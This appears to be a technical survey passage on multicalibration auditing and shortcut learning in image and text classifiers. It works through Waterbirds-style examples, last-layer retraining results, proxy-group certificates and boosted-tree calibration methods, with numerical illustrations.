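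The groups that the paper has in mind are easy to name, since a program can check which answer is longer in every new comparison. S is harder to name because, in the example, a and membership in S together determine the label, so supplying the group's indicator amounts to supplying the label. The corollary is correct for S as well, but using it requires somebody to have already solved the problem that the model failed to solve.

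### A certificate that looks small

An auditor who cannot tell exactly who belongs to a group may have a proxy for it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) studies developers who have inputs and labels but no record of group membership, perhaps because privacy rules keep patients' race out of the data. Someone else gives them a proxy group, defined as a function of the available features, and its error rate, err, which is the share of the population it misclassifies. The true group may depend on information missing from the input, so the paper's analysis also covers cases like the loan file without the applicant's income.

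Their bound on the multicalibration violation for the true group is

min(err, √(MSE × err)) + the violation on the proxy group.

The two violations can differ only because of inputs that the proxy misclassifies. These inputs make up a share err of the population, and none has a residual larger than 1, which gives the first term in the minimum. Cauchy–Schwarz gives the second. A developer can compute every quantity in the formula, which is an advantage over a bound that contains λ.

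The simplest proxy for S is the rule that nobody belongs to it. This rule misclassifies the 5% who do, so err = 0.05. An empty group has no violation, and √(0.0475 × 0.05) is about 0.0487. The certificate therefore guarantees that the shortcut model is multicalibrated on S to within 0.049. Bharti and colleagues write that a developer can deploy with confidence once the certificate is below the required α. At α = 0.05, the shortcut model meets this requirement, although for every member of S it is 95 points overconfident about the label it predicts.

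The certificate is correct. The true violation, summed over the two output levels, is 0.0475, so the certified bound of 0.0487 is nearly exact. But both figures are averages over the whole population. Dividing the bound by the mass of S, 0.05, gives 0.97 within S, which is high enough to warn that the model may fail badly there. For any group of mass m, the empty proxy certifies a violation of at most m, whatever the model does. In the experiments of Bharti and colleagues, the certified levels after adjustment were around 0.1, which alone gives no information about a group smaller than a tenth of the population.

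The certificate also does not distinguish harmful models from harmless ones. When annotators flip one label in ten, a model that outputs the exact probabilities still has a mean squared error of 0.09, all from label noise, and its certificate under the empty proxy is 0.05. The shortcut model has a gap of 0.76 and the same certificate. The product λμ does distinguish the two models, because λ excludes label noise and is zero for the first.

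It would help to report a second number alongside the usual violation, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) does. That paper divides each group's error by the group's mass and reports the largest result. For the shortcut model this number would be 0.95, but computing it requires knowing who is in S.

### When an unrecoverable group is still safe

The product λμ is small if either factor is small, so a representation can protect a group that it cannot recover, as long as it captures the model's errors. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* emphasizes this and reports a dataset in which membership in one kind of group could be recovered no better than chance, yet the correction still removed most of the bias there.

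The same can happen with a shortcut-failure group. The next table gives the best prediction from each combination of the two features, with exact multicalibration.

| Representation contains | Output | Determines S? | λ | Largest gap on S in any band | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a | 0.95 or 0.05 | No | 0.218 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only c | 1 or 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 or 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
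| Neither | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | 0 | 2.18 |

A representation that contains only the bird cannot be used to tell which photographs are in S, since S includes 5% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. It is still enough to predict the label, because the bird determines the label. In this case, a probe's failure to recover S would be no cause for alarm.

With neither feature, the bound is 2.18, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. The true gap is zero because the errors cancel across S, even though the representation misses both the error and the group. The errors do not cancel within either half of S. On landbirds over water, for example, an output of 0.5 is too high by 0.5.

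Economists call the same structure omitted variable bias, the error in an estimated effect when an analysis leaves out a variable. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a wide class of estimates, this bias is the covariance between two errors caused by the omission, one in predicting the outcome and the other in the weights that turn outcomes into the estimate. If the correlation ρ between these errors is zero, so is the bias. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden variable U has a standard normal distribution, the treatment equals U², and the outcome is a multiple of the treatment plus U. U accounts for everything left unexplained in both treatment and outcome, but leaving it out causes no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated.

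In a shortcut problem, the definition of S makes a small ρ unlikely. When the representation has only the shortcut, the correlation between uncaptured error and uncaptured membership is −1 in one band and +1 in the other. Label noise does not change this, since it affects neither membership nor error as λ defines it. An analyst therefore has to rely on λ, that is, on how much the representation contains about the causal feature.

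A model can still fail on landbirds over water when its representation contains some information about the bird. Suppose the representation contains the background, a, and a signal about the bird that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background. When the signal indicates a landbird over water, it favours "landbird" by 9 to 1, but the background favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1, so the best prediction is still a 68% chance of a waterbird. Averaged over all landbirds on water, including those for which the signal is wrong, the predicted probability of a waterbird is 0.71 with a 90% reliable signal, 0.52 at 95% and 0.17 at 99%. Each of these models is perfectly multicalibrated for every function of its representation. The prediction for a landbird on water changes to "landbird" only if the signal is more reliable than the background.

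## Do networks that rely on a shortcut still encode the causal feature?

We need experiments to tell whether a real network's representation contains a usable signal about the causal feature. Evidence from 2020 suggested that networks tend to lose the feature, but experiments from 2022 found it almost intact in networks that failed badly on their worst group. The results differ mainly because the conditions varied, including how often the shortcut fails in the training data, how much harder the causal feature is to learn, how noisy the labels are, and what the network learned before it was trained on the task.

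### Experiments in which the feature goes missing

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images of colored, textured shapes, then tested how well linear probes could decode color, shape and texture from the frozen networks' activations. In untrained networks, color was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to decode and the others harder, though they stayed above chance. When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favored the one that was easier to decode before training. The other feature sometimes became harder to decode than in an untrained network.

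Their experiment with 32-bit strings is closer to a shortcut problem. Half of each string carried an easy feature that a linear function can extract, and the other half carried a hard feature that requires an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on it than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature was more predictive. Decoders could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that used it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. In networks that relied on the easy feature instead, the hard feature was present in the input but apparently not in the representation.

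Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. Simplicity bias is trained networks' tendency to rely on the simplest feature. To test for it, they shuffled one feature across examples, which breaks its link to the label, and checked whether the network's outputs changed.

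One of their datasets is the Dominoes images described earlier, in which a digit sits above a car or truck and both halves agree with the label. Four standard architectures classified these images perfectly, and shuffling the vehicles left their outputs essentially unchanged. Yet a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. On synthetic data, the bias also reduced accuracy, because networks relied on a simple feature with 95% predictive power and ignored complex features with 100% predictive power.

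The shuffling test examines only outputs, so it can't show whether the representation lacks the vehicle or the head ignores it. A theorem in the same paper concerns the hidden units. When a network with one hidden layer is trained on a simple and a complex coordinate that both predict the label, the weights on the simple coordinate grow, while those on the complex one stay close to their random starting values. The network therefore learns almost nothing about the complex coordinate, although the hidden units still carry a trace of it from initialization. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously for networks of this kind and showed that they have it.

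### How an easy feature crowds out a harder one

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for one likely mechanism, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes it in terms of how quickly a network learns each feature. Training adjusts a network in response to its remaining errors, so once the network classifies an example correctly from a feature it learned quickly, that example contributes little to further adjustments, and the network may never learn the other features. In the paper's demonstration, a small shift in the training points made one of two features sufficient to separate the classes, and the network then did not use the other. Longer training and several kinds of regularization did not change this.

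In the two-feature example, the training signal for the causal feature c depends on how often the shortcut a fails. With the usual logistic loss, the signal for the weight on a feature is the average of the residual times the feature, the same average that the multiaccuracy test uses. For c, this average is 0.5 at the start of training, when the model outputs 0.5 for every input. Once the model has learned everything it can from a, the average is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of training inputs on which a fails. That is 0.095 for q = 0.05, about a fifth of the original signal, and about 0.02 for q = 0.01. If the shortcut never fails in the training data, the average is zero and there is no incentive to learn c.

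Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, proved how lopsided the early stage of training can be. They analyze a two-layer convolutional network on images that contain a causal patch of strength β_c and a shortcut patch of strength β_s. The network first learns the shortcut, and almost nothing about the causal feature, if

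β_c³ < β_s³ · (1 − 2q).

At q = 0.05, a causal feature only 3.5% weaker than the shortcut meets this condition. The theorem covers only an initial period of training, not what the network learns later.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) reports the same order of learning on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and recorded its outputs for landbirds on land when it was given the whole photograph, only the bird, or only the background. The outputs for the background settled much sooner than those for the bird. They also show pairs of photographs that have very similar representations, both in this network and in the larger pretrained model CLIP, and that share a background even when the birds look quite different.

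Such pairs suggest that the background dominates the representation, but the network may still encode the bird. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to predict both an easy and a hard feature had representations much like those of networks that used only the easy one. Similarity between representations is therefore a poor test of whether a feature is missing.

### Retraining only the last layer

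Kirichenko and colleagues tested for the causal feature more directly. They took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet and trained them further on several versions of Waterbirds. They then tested each network on ordinary test photographs and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group.

| Training photographs | Ordinary test photographs | Birds on grey |
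|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was given no mismatched photographs during this training. It misclassified most of its worst group, yet it recognized birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on those images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a photograph's logit, the score that is converted into a probability, was close to the sum of the logits for its bird and its background. Such a network fails when the background's contribution outweighs the bird's.

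Birds can also reduce these networks' accuracy, so the networks are not simply biased toward backgrounds. When the task was to identify the background and the bird was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary photographs and 93.1% on photographs with the birds removed.

Removing part of an image is an imperfect test because the blank area may itself push the network's prediction toward one class. Last-layer retraining avoids this problem. It keeps the trained layers that produce the representation and replaces the head with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The background no longer predicts the label in that set, so using it doesn't help the new head classify the examples.

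About 500 photographs were enough to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. It rose from 21.7% to 89.0% even when the network's main training data contained no blond men.

The gains were smaller for text. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of words such as "never". Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is any mention of certain identity groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%. These experiments used BERT, which is far smaller than current language models, so it is unclear how far the results apply to those models.

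### Dominoes, and a revealing baseline

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on many photographs before they were trained on birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the Dominoes images. The digit in the top half, a 0 or a 1, is again the shortcut. Besides the dataset with vehicles in the bottom half, they made one with a second digit (7 or 9) and one with clothing (a coat or a dress).

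When the shortcut matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. A decoder fitted to group-balanced data still recovered the digit and the clothing well, but not the vehicle. When the shortcut matched in 99% or 95% of training images, the decoder recovered all three almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

A baseline in the paper's appendix makes the result at 100% look weaker. Networks trained only on the top halves of images, with just the last layer retrained on complete images, still scored 92.5% on the second digit, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. The networks trained on complete images clearly beat this baseline only on the second digit, where they scored 99%. On clothing the two were about equal, so the decoder may have been using general-purpose detectors of edges and shapes rather than anything the network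 had learned about coats. In the 99% and 95% settings, decoding beat the baseline on all three datasets.

This pattern fits the gradient calculation, in which a few exceptions preserve some training signal for the causal feature. The change is more gradual for digits colored to match their class. With a small network and five classes, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% when the color matched in 95% of the training images. When the color matched in all of them, retraining raised it from 0% to 77.3%, where chance accuracy is 20%.

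### Where the features come from

In the Waterbirds experiments, most of the information about birds came from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two stages of training and measured worst-group accuracy for each combination.

| Training of the representation | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |
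| ImageNet only | n/a | 88.7% |

The retrained head did nearly as well on the worst group when the representation had been trained on ImageNet alone as when it had been trained on both ImageNet and Waterbirds, but little better than chance when it had been trained on Waterbirds alone. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found an even starker result with ConvNext Large, a bigger image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species as classes. It scored 94% before its representation was trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a network learns features.

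The results on CelebA, whose training set is large enough to learn from, are somewhat reassuring. A network trained only on CelebA reached 85.0% after retraining, compared with 73.1% for one trained only on ImageNet. At least some shortcut-reliant networks therefore learn the causal feature from the biased data itself.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether training methods designed for robustness produce better representations. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO gave 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the scores were 91.1% and 90%. Across their six datasets, none of the robust methods they tried kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from retraining, which suggests that their last layers already weighted the features well. Robust training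 therefore seems to improve mainly the last layer.

The choice of network mattered more. On most of the image datasets, networks with higher average accuracy on ordinary data also encoded the causal feature better, whether they were convolutional networks or vision transformers. This is encouraging for newer models, at least on natural photographs.

### When training damages the causal feature

Most of these benchmarks share a favorable property: the causal feature determines the label almost perfectly and the shortcut does not. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes this as one of the most canonical cases in the field. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, asked what happens without it. Let η_core be the noise that remains in the label once the causal feature is known, and η_spu the noise in the shortcut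 once the label is known. For a two-layer linear network with squared loss, they show that the best fit to the training data puts a share

η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight on the causal feature. If η_core is half of η_spu, the share is 80%. If it is twice η_spu, the share is 20%. A new head then has to amplify a faint causal signal and, with it, whatever the same units carry from the shortcut.

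The paper proves that when the causal feature has less noise than the shortcut (η_core < η_spu), the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error. The paper also proves a lower bound for when the causal feature has more noise, and this bound can be far above the optimum. Experiments on Dominoes images, starting from an ImageNet network, agree with the theory. Training on the biased data improved later decoding of the causal feature when that feature had less noise than the shortcut. When it had more noise, training made the representation worse.

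Ye and colleagues put the noise in Waterbirds at 0% for the bird and 5% for the background, so the dataset easily meets the condition. (The mislabelled species make the first figure slightly too low.)

Careless labelling alone need not violate the condition. If annotators flip one label in ten in the two-feature example, the causal feature disagrees with the recorded label in 10% of cases and the shortcut disagrees with it in 14%. A violation is more likely when the shortcut is a consequence of the recorded label. Izmailov and colleagues use a set of chest X-rays in which most patients diagnosed with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, which is part of the treatment. The drain could track the diagnosis more closely than anything visible in the lung.

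Low noise doesn't guarantee that a network learns the causal feature either. In the bit-string experiment, the hard feature, an exclusive-or, was more reliable than the easy one, but the network still relied on the easy one. The linear theory does not capture hard features like this.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the data have a colored patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

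The average of those two groups rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so on photographs without a patch, the new head mostly called more lesions malignant and was only slightly better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. On Waterbirds, in the same paper, the corresponding average for birds on land rose from 86.2% to 94.1%, so the new head did become better at recognizing birds.

Le and colleagues also examined single units of the representation. Some responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when no patch was present, and to the patch otherwise. Reweighting can't repair such a unit, because the unit stops responding to the lesion in exactly the images that contain the shortcut. The evidence is a handful of activation maps, which the researchers caution may be inaccurate. Still, it suggests that a network may encode a feature on most inputs but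 not on those where the shortcut is present.

### What the decoders had that an auditor may lack

The decoders in these experiments learned from group-balanced data, where the shortcut carries no information about the label, so any accuracy above chance has to come from other features. In ordinary data where the shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples, a decoder can reach 95% accuracy from the shortcut alone and needs the causal feature only for the last five points.

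In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-50 and BERT on four benchmarks. They found that retraining on held-out data did not help the worst group when the data had the same group proportions as the training set, but produced large gains when the data was better balanced. Earlier researchers had reported that ordinary held-out data also helps, which would have been useful to auditors. Hill and colleagues attribute those earlier results mainly to unnoticed balancing, for example through a procedure that gives extra weight to examples the original model got wrong.

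Linear decoders have their own simplicity bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the usual preference for small weights. If a representation varies little along some direction, a decoder needs a large weight to use it. For the same effect on the output, the penalty on squared weights is inversely proportional to the variance along that direction. If the standard deviation is five times as large along the background direction as along the bird direction, the penalty for using the bird is 25 times as large.

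In their simulation, the shortcut had five times the scale of the causal feature and agreed with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples. When there were enough irrelevant coordinates, the decoder classified most examples by the shortcut and used the noise in those coordinates to memorize the exceptions. A decoder could also memorize the exceptions in Waterbirds, because the ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 coordinates and the training set has only 240 mismatched photographs.

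Whitening, which rescales the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removed much of this preference without any group labels. It also improved worst-group accuracy on real benchmarks. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from how people fit decoders, and is fixable. An auditor has a further advantage because it fits the model's residuals, which already exclude the shortcut's contribution. However, it has no more exceptions to learn from than a decoder does.

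To balance the groups, someone must first identify the shortcut and label the data for it. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under more realistic conditions, with little data and validation sets that had the same strong correlation as the training data. They found that labelling the groups by hand is often infeasible. An automated tool that clusters heatmaps of the model's decisions worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The validation sets also contained too few examples that went against the correlation to choose reliably among the corrected models.

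## If the causal feature is encoded, will an auditor on the same representation find the failure?

Training a network's head already removes the violations that the simplest auditors could find. The head is usually a logistic regression on the representation φ. It computes p = σ(w · φ + b), where σ turns any number into a probability. For the usual log loss, the derivative with respect to the weight on coordinate φⱼ is the average of (p − y)φⱼ. At the minimum all these derivatives are zero, so

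E[(y − p)φ] = 0,

and the intercept b gives E[y − p] = 0 in the same way. A linear auditor is a weighted sum of the coordinates of φ plus a constant, so its average product with the residual is also zero. A fully fitted, unregularised head therefore passes every linear multiaccuracy test on its training data, even with a tolerance of zero.

Regularisation weakens this only slightly. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a head trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights is still multiaccurate, up to a tolerance set by the strength of the penalty. With the more common penalty on squared weights, the multiaccuracy violation along each coordinate is proportional to that coordinate's weight.

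This makes the networks of Kirichenko and colleagues seem puzzling, because they encode the bird but rely too much on the background. In the two-feature example, the causal feature c is a witness against the shortcut model, with a violation of 0.095. If c were a coordinate of φ, a fully fitted head could not have that violation on its training data. So if a head neglects an encoded feature, either it was not fitted all the way to the minimum or the violation no longer appeared in its training residuals.

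### Why the labels must be fresh

Memorisation hides the problem in this way. Suppose a network's outputs are within 0.01 of the label on every training photograph, including the few landbirds on water. Every residual is then at most 0.01 in absolute value, so no auditor with values between −1 and 1 can have a violation above 0.01 on these photographs. This limit applies even to the exact indicator of the shortcut-failure group S, although the network may misclassify most new members of S.

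In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) set labelled data aside for the correction algorithm because neural networks usually fit their training sets very closely. A network may therefore already look multicalibrated on its training data, leaving the algorithm nothing to correct. Setting data aside leaves less for training, which can lower accuracy. On a dataset of mortgage applications, the split that gave the lowest calibration error on the worst group reduced accuracy by about 2%.

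An auditor who already knows to test c needs few fresh labels. In the two-feature example, the product of the residual and c averages 0.095, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With 100 fresh labels, that average is almost five standard errors from zero.

Searching for the witness takes many more samples. A linear auditor fitted to 2,000 photographs, using the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 representation, can match almost any residuals exactly, including pure noise, so any witness it finds must be checked on a second, fresh sample. The theory of Kim and colleagues assumes a new sample for every round of correction.

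### What minimising the loss guarantees

A similar argument applies to whole networks. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider auditors that a network with k nodes can compute from the input and the model's output. They prove that, for all but at most (k + 2)/α² values of n, a network with n nodes and the lowest squared error possible at that size is multicalibrated to within α for all these auditors.

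The proof reuses the correction step. Suppose f has the lowest squared error of any network with n nodes, and an auditor g with k nodes has a violation β against it. Adding βg to f's output and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 lowers the squared error by at least β². The corrected model is a network with n + k + 2 nodes, so if β exceeds α, adding k + 2 nodes lowers the best achievable error by more than α². That error starts at 1 or less and never rises as networks grow, so it can drop this much at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, no auditor with k nodes has a violation above α against the best network.

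The same proof covers auditors of the network's own representation. The network has already computed their inputs, so the corrected model needs only the auditor's few extra nodes. If the representation contains c as a coordinate, a single node can read it, and a violation of 0.095 can remain at no more than about 330 network sizes. If an auditor instead needs a million nodes to recognise the bird from pixels, the bound allows about 110 million such sizes, too many to guarantee anything about a practical network.

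Błasiok and colleagues also give cases where the best model of a given size does fail, all involving models that can read only a limited number of inputs. If the label is the majority vote of nine random bits and the model can read only eight, the ninth bit is a witness with a violation of 0.137, whatever the model does with the others. More capacity would remove the problem, but further optimisation would not.

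The theorem also requires the network's error on the whole population to be close to the minimum possible for its size. If the error is within ε of that minimum, the guaranteed tolerance rises to √(α² + ε). Ruling out the violation of 0.095 therefore requires ε below about 0.009. If the shortcut fails in 1% of cases instead of 5%, the violation is about 0.02 and ε must be below 0.0004. Ordinary training may not get this close because of gradient starvation, in which fitting an easy feature removes the gradient needed to learn a harder one.

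Błasiok and colleagues note that their result does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, and that it assumes practically unlimited data and computation. They suggest that models trained in a single pass through a very large dataset, as most large language models are, may come closer to these conditions. The theorem also does not cover groups that only networks larger than k can recognise.

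A witness on the representation is mostly evidence that training stopped too early. If training did not stop too early, small auditors will usually find nothing, whether or not the model is right on S.

### A failure that linear tests miss

Minimising the loss over heads alone guarantees much less than minimising it over whole networks, because a linear head cannot make every correction. Suppose the label now records whether an existing bird classifier is right, and a new model must estimate the probability that it is. The new model's representation contains a, the background, and c, the bird. Each is +1 or −1 equally often, and they disagree in 5% of cases. The classifier is right 92.6% of the time when they agree and 40% when they disagree, or 90% overall.

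The best logistic head gives a and c no weight and outputs 0.9 for every input. The average residual is 0.026 where the features agree and −0.5 where they disagree. The features agree in 95% of photographs with a water background and disagree in 5%, so the average residual for these photographs is 0.95 × 0.026 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0. The average is also zero for land backgrounds, waterbirds and landbirds. Every linear test therefore gives zero, although the model is overconfident by 50 percentage points where the features disagree.

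Adding a calibration test doesn't help, since the model outputs 0.9 and the label rate is 0.9. Confidence bands made S linear in the earlier two-feature example, but they don't help here because all inputs are in one band. Kim and colleagues search for witnesses separately among outputs above and below one half, and that split would fail for the same reason. Gopalan and colleagues recommend combining multiaccuracy with overall calibration, which is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy alone, but with linear auditors this model satisfies both exactly.

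An auditor that can multiply the two features finds the failure. The product ac is 1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree, so its violation is 0.95 × 0.026 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05. A decision tree with two levels of splits can represent the same function, and so can a network with two hidden ReLU units, because ac = 1 − |a − c| and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Correcting the model along this function and a constant moves its output to 0.926 on the agreement group and 0.4 on the disagreement group.

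A search may still fail to find this function. Most tree-fitting algorithms choose one split at a time, taking whichever reduces the error most. Here, splitting on a or c alone doesn't reduce the error, but splitting on both does. With only these two features, chance differences in the sample will usually lead the algorithm to split on one of them, and the second split then isolates the group. With 2,048 coordinates, the first split will probably use an irrelevant one.

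Testing every pairwise product avoids this problem but needs more data. Lee and Kondor's quadratic probe recovered an exclusive-or from a 64-dimensional representation, which has about 2,000 pairwise products. A ResNet-50 representation has 2.1 million. An auditor could first reduce the representation to a few dozen directions, as long as this keeps both features.

### A failure that the audit finds but does not fix

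The previous sections showed that the best prediction can still follow the background when the representation holds only a noisy signal of the bird. The same case shows what a successful audit achieves. The background matches the label 95% of the time, the encoded signal s matches it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent given the label. At first, the model does not use s and outputs 0.95 for every water scene.

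The average product of the residual and the signal s is 0.076, so even a linear multiaccuracy test with fresh labels detects the model's failure. The table shows the effect of correction on 1,000 photographs with a water background. The effect on photographs with a land background is symmetric.

| Signal indicates | Photographs | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
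| Waterbird | 860 | 855 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.994 |
| Landbird | 140 | 95 | 45 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

After the correction, the model still predicts "waterbird" when the background and the signal disagree, but with confidence 0.68 instead of 0.95. It misclassifies all 50 landbirds both before and after the correction. The confidence is now accurate for the 140 photographs as a set, and the mean squared error falls from 0.0475 to 0.0355. For five of the landbirds, the signal is also wrong, so the correction raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer to 0.994.

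No further audit of this representation can help, because the corrected output is already the best prediction from a and s. A logistic head trained to minimum loss on the same distribution learns the same output, with a weight of 2.94 on the background and 2.20 on the signal. A network with this head gets every member of S wrong, even though it encodes the causal feature, gives it the optimal weight for this distribution, and passes every audit of its representation.

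Last-layer retraining on group-balanced data, which greatly raised worst-group accuracy in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, does change the decision. The new head gives the background a weight of zero and keeps the signal's weight at 2.20. It outputs 0.9 when the signal indicates a waterbird and 0.1 otherwise. It correctly classifies 45 of the 50 landbirds and 855 of the 950 waterbirds, so accuracy falls from 95% to 90%.

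An audit on the original distribution would flag this head. Its output averages 0.79 on water scenes, but 95% of those photographs show waterbirds. The background is therefore a witness, with a violation of 0.162, more than twice the violation that flagged the original shortcut model. Correcting this violation would restore the outputs in the last column of the table, including the 50 errors.

Multicalibration recovers the best probabilities for the audit distribution, in which the background is the more reliable clue, while retraining on balanced data estimates what the probabilities would be if the background were unrelated to the label. An auditor with ordinary data has no reason to prefer the second set of probabilities.

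### What correction achieves in practice

Hansen and colleagues tested whether multicalibration algorithms improve real models. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, and ran the algorithms more than 45,000 times. Their main measure was the worst group's calibration error, smoothed to avoid choosing confidence bands arbitrarily.

On tabular data, models that were already calibrated gained little. For a small neural network on a medical survey dataset, the worst-group error rose from 0.086 after ordinary training to 0.104 after the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%. Poorly calibrated models gained a lot, as when the error of a naive Bayes classifier on the same data fell from 0.287 to 0.104.

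The first-order condition explains part of this pattern. Many of the tabular groups were features or conjunctions of features. If a group's indicator is an input to a logistic regression, training removes the model's average bias on that group without any audit.

Larger models had more room for improvement. The same algorithm reduced worst-group error in five of six experiments on images and text:

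| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, lymph node images | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 |

For the images, Hansen and colleagues defined the groups with metadata that the models never received. The correction algorithm did receive the group memberships, so these results don't show whether an auditor could have found the groups in the representation.

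Isotonic regression, a much simpler method, often did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithm. It fits a rising curve from a model's outputs to the observed label frequencies and uses no information about groups. It reduced worst-group error in four of the six experiments, and for toxic comments it reduced it to 0.032, lower than the multicalibration algorithm did. Much of the error on these groups must therefore have been miscalibration that the groups shared. Isotonic regression would not help the background model in the bird example, whose outputs already match the overall frequencies.

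The multicalibration algorithms were also hard to tune. Across 30 tabular experiments, the best setting for one algorithm varied among at least 15 options, and many settings gave no improvement over ordinary training. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a standard calibration method first, then checking the worst group. This is sensible when someone can list the groups, but the check can't be done without that list.

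### Searching for groups that nobody has named

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no list of groups. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. The method takes the features and the model's output as inputs and fits boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees in which each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Because the output is one of the inputs, a tree can isolate a region such as "landbird, output above 0.9". The corrections change the outputs, and therefore the regions, so the method repeats the process until the error on validation data stops falling. If the first round doesn't reduce that error, the method returns the original model.

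On 11 tabular datasets, the method reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56.1% across a large, automatically generated set of groups. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which had to work from a short list of groups, reduced it by 1.4%. On the listed groups, the average reductions were closer, at 54% for the method and 36% for the algorithm. In live tests at Meta, the method significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models.

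None of these experiments audits a network's hidden representation for a shortcut, and the method's safeguard against overfitting would make such an audit harder. Tax and colleagues require the sum of p(1 − p) over the inputs in each final region of a tree to reach 20. At an output of 0.95, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, so a region needs more than 420 members, but the Waterbirds training set has only 184 landbirds on water. At 0.99, a region needs more than 2,000. The groups with the most confident errors are therefore the hardest to isolate. The trees could still make progress by lowering the output for all landbirds together, which would also bring the landbirds on water closer to the threshold for a region of their own.

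Boosting can also protect groups that no single tree describes. Ye and Li distinguish the class that the auditor searches in each round from the class that the final model is calibrated for, which contains every function that sums of functions in the searched class can approximate. If the auditor searches linear functions of a fixed representation, their sums are also linear, so further rounds don't enlarge the class. In the example with the constant output of 0.9, sums of single-split trees can't represent the product of the two features, because each tree depends on only one of them. Trees with two levels of splits can represent the product, and sums of many such trees form a far richer class.

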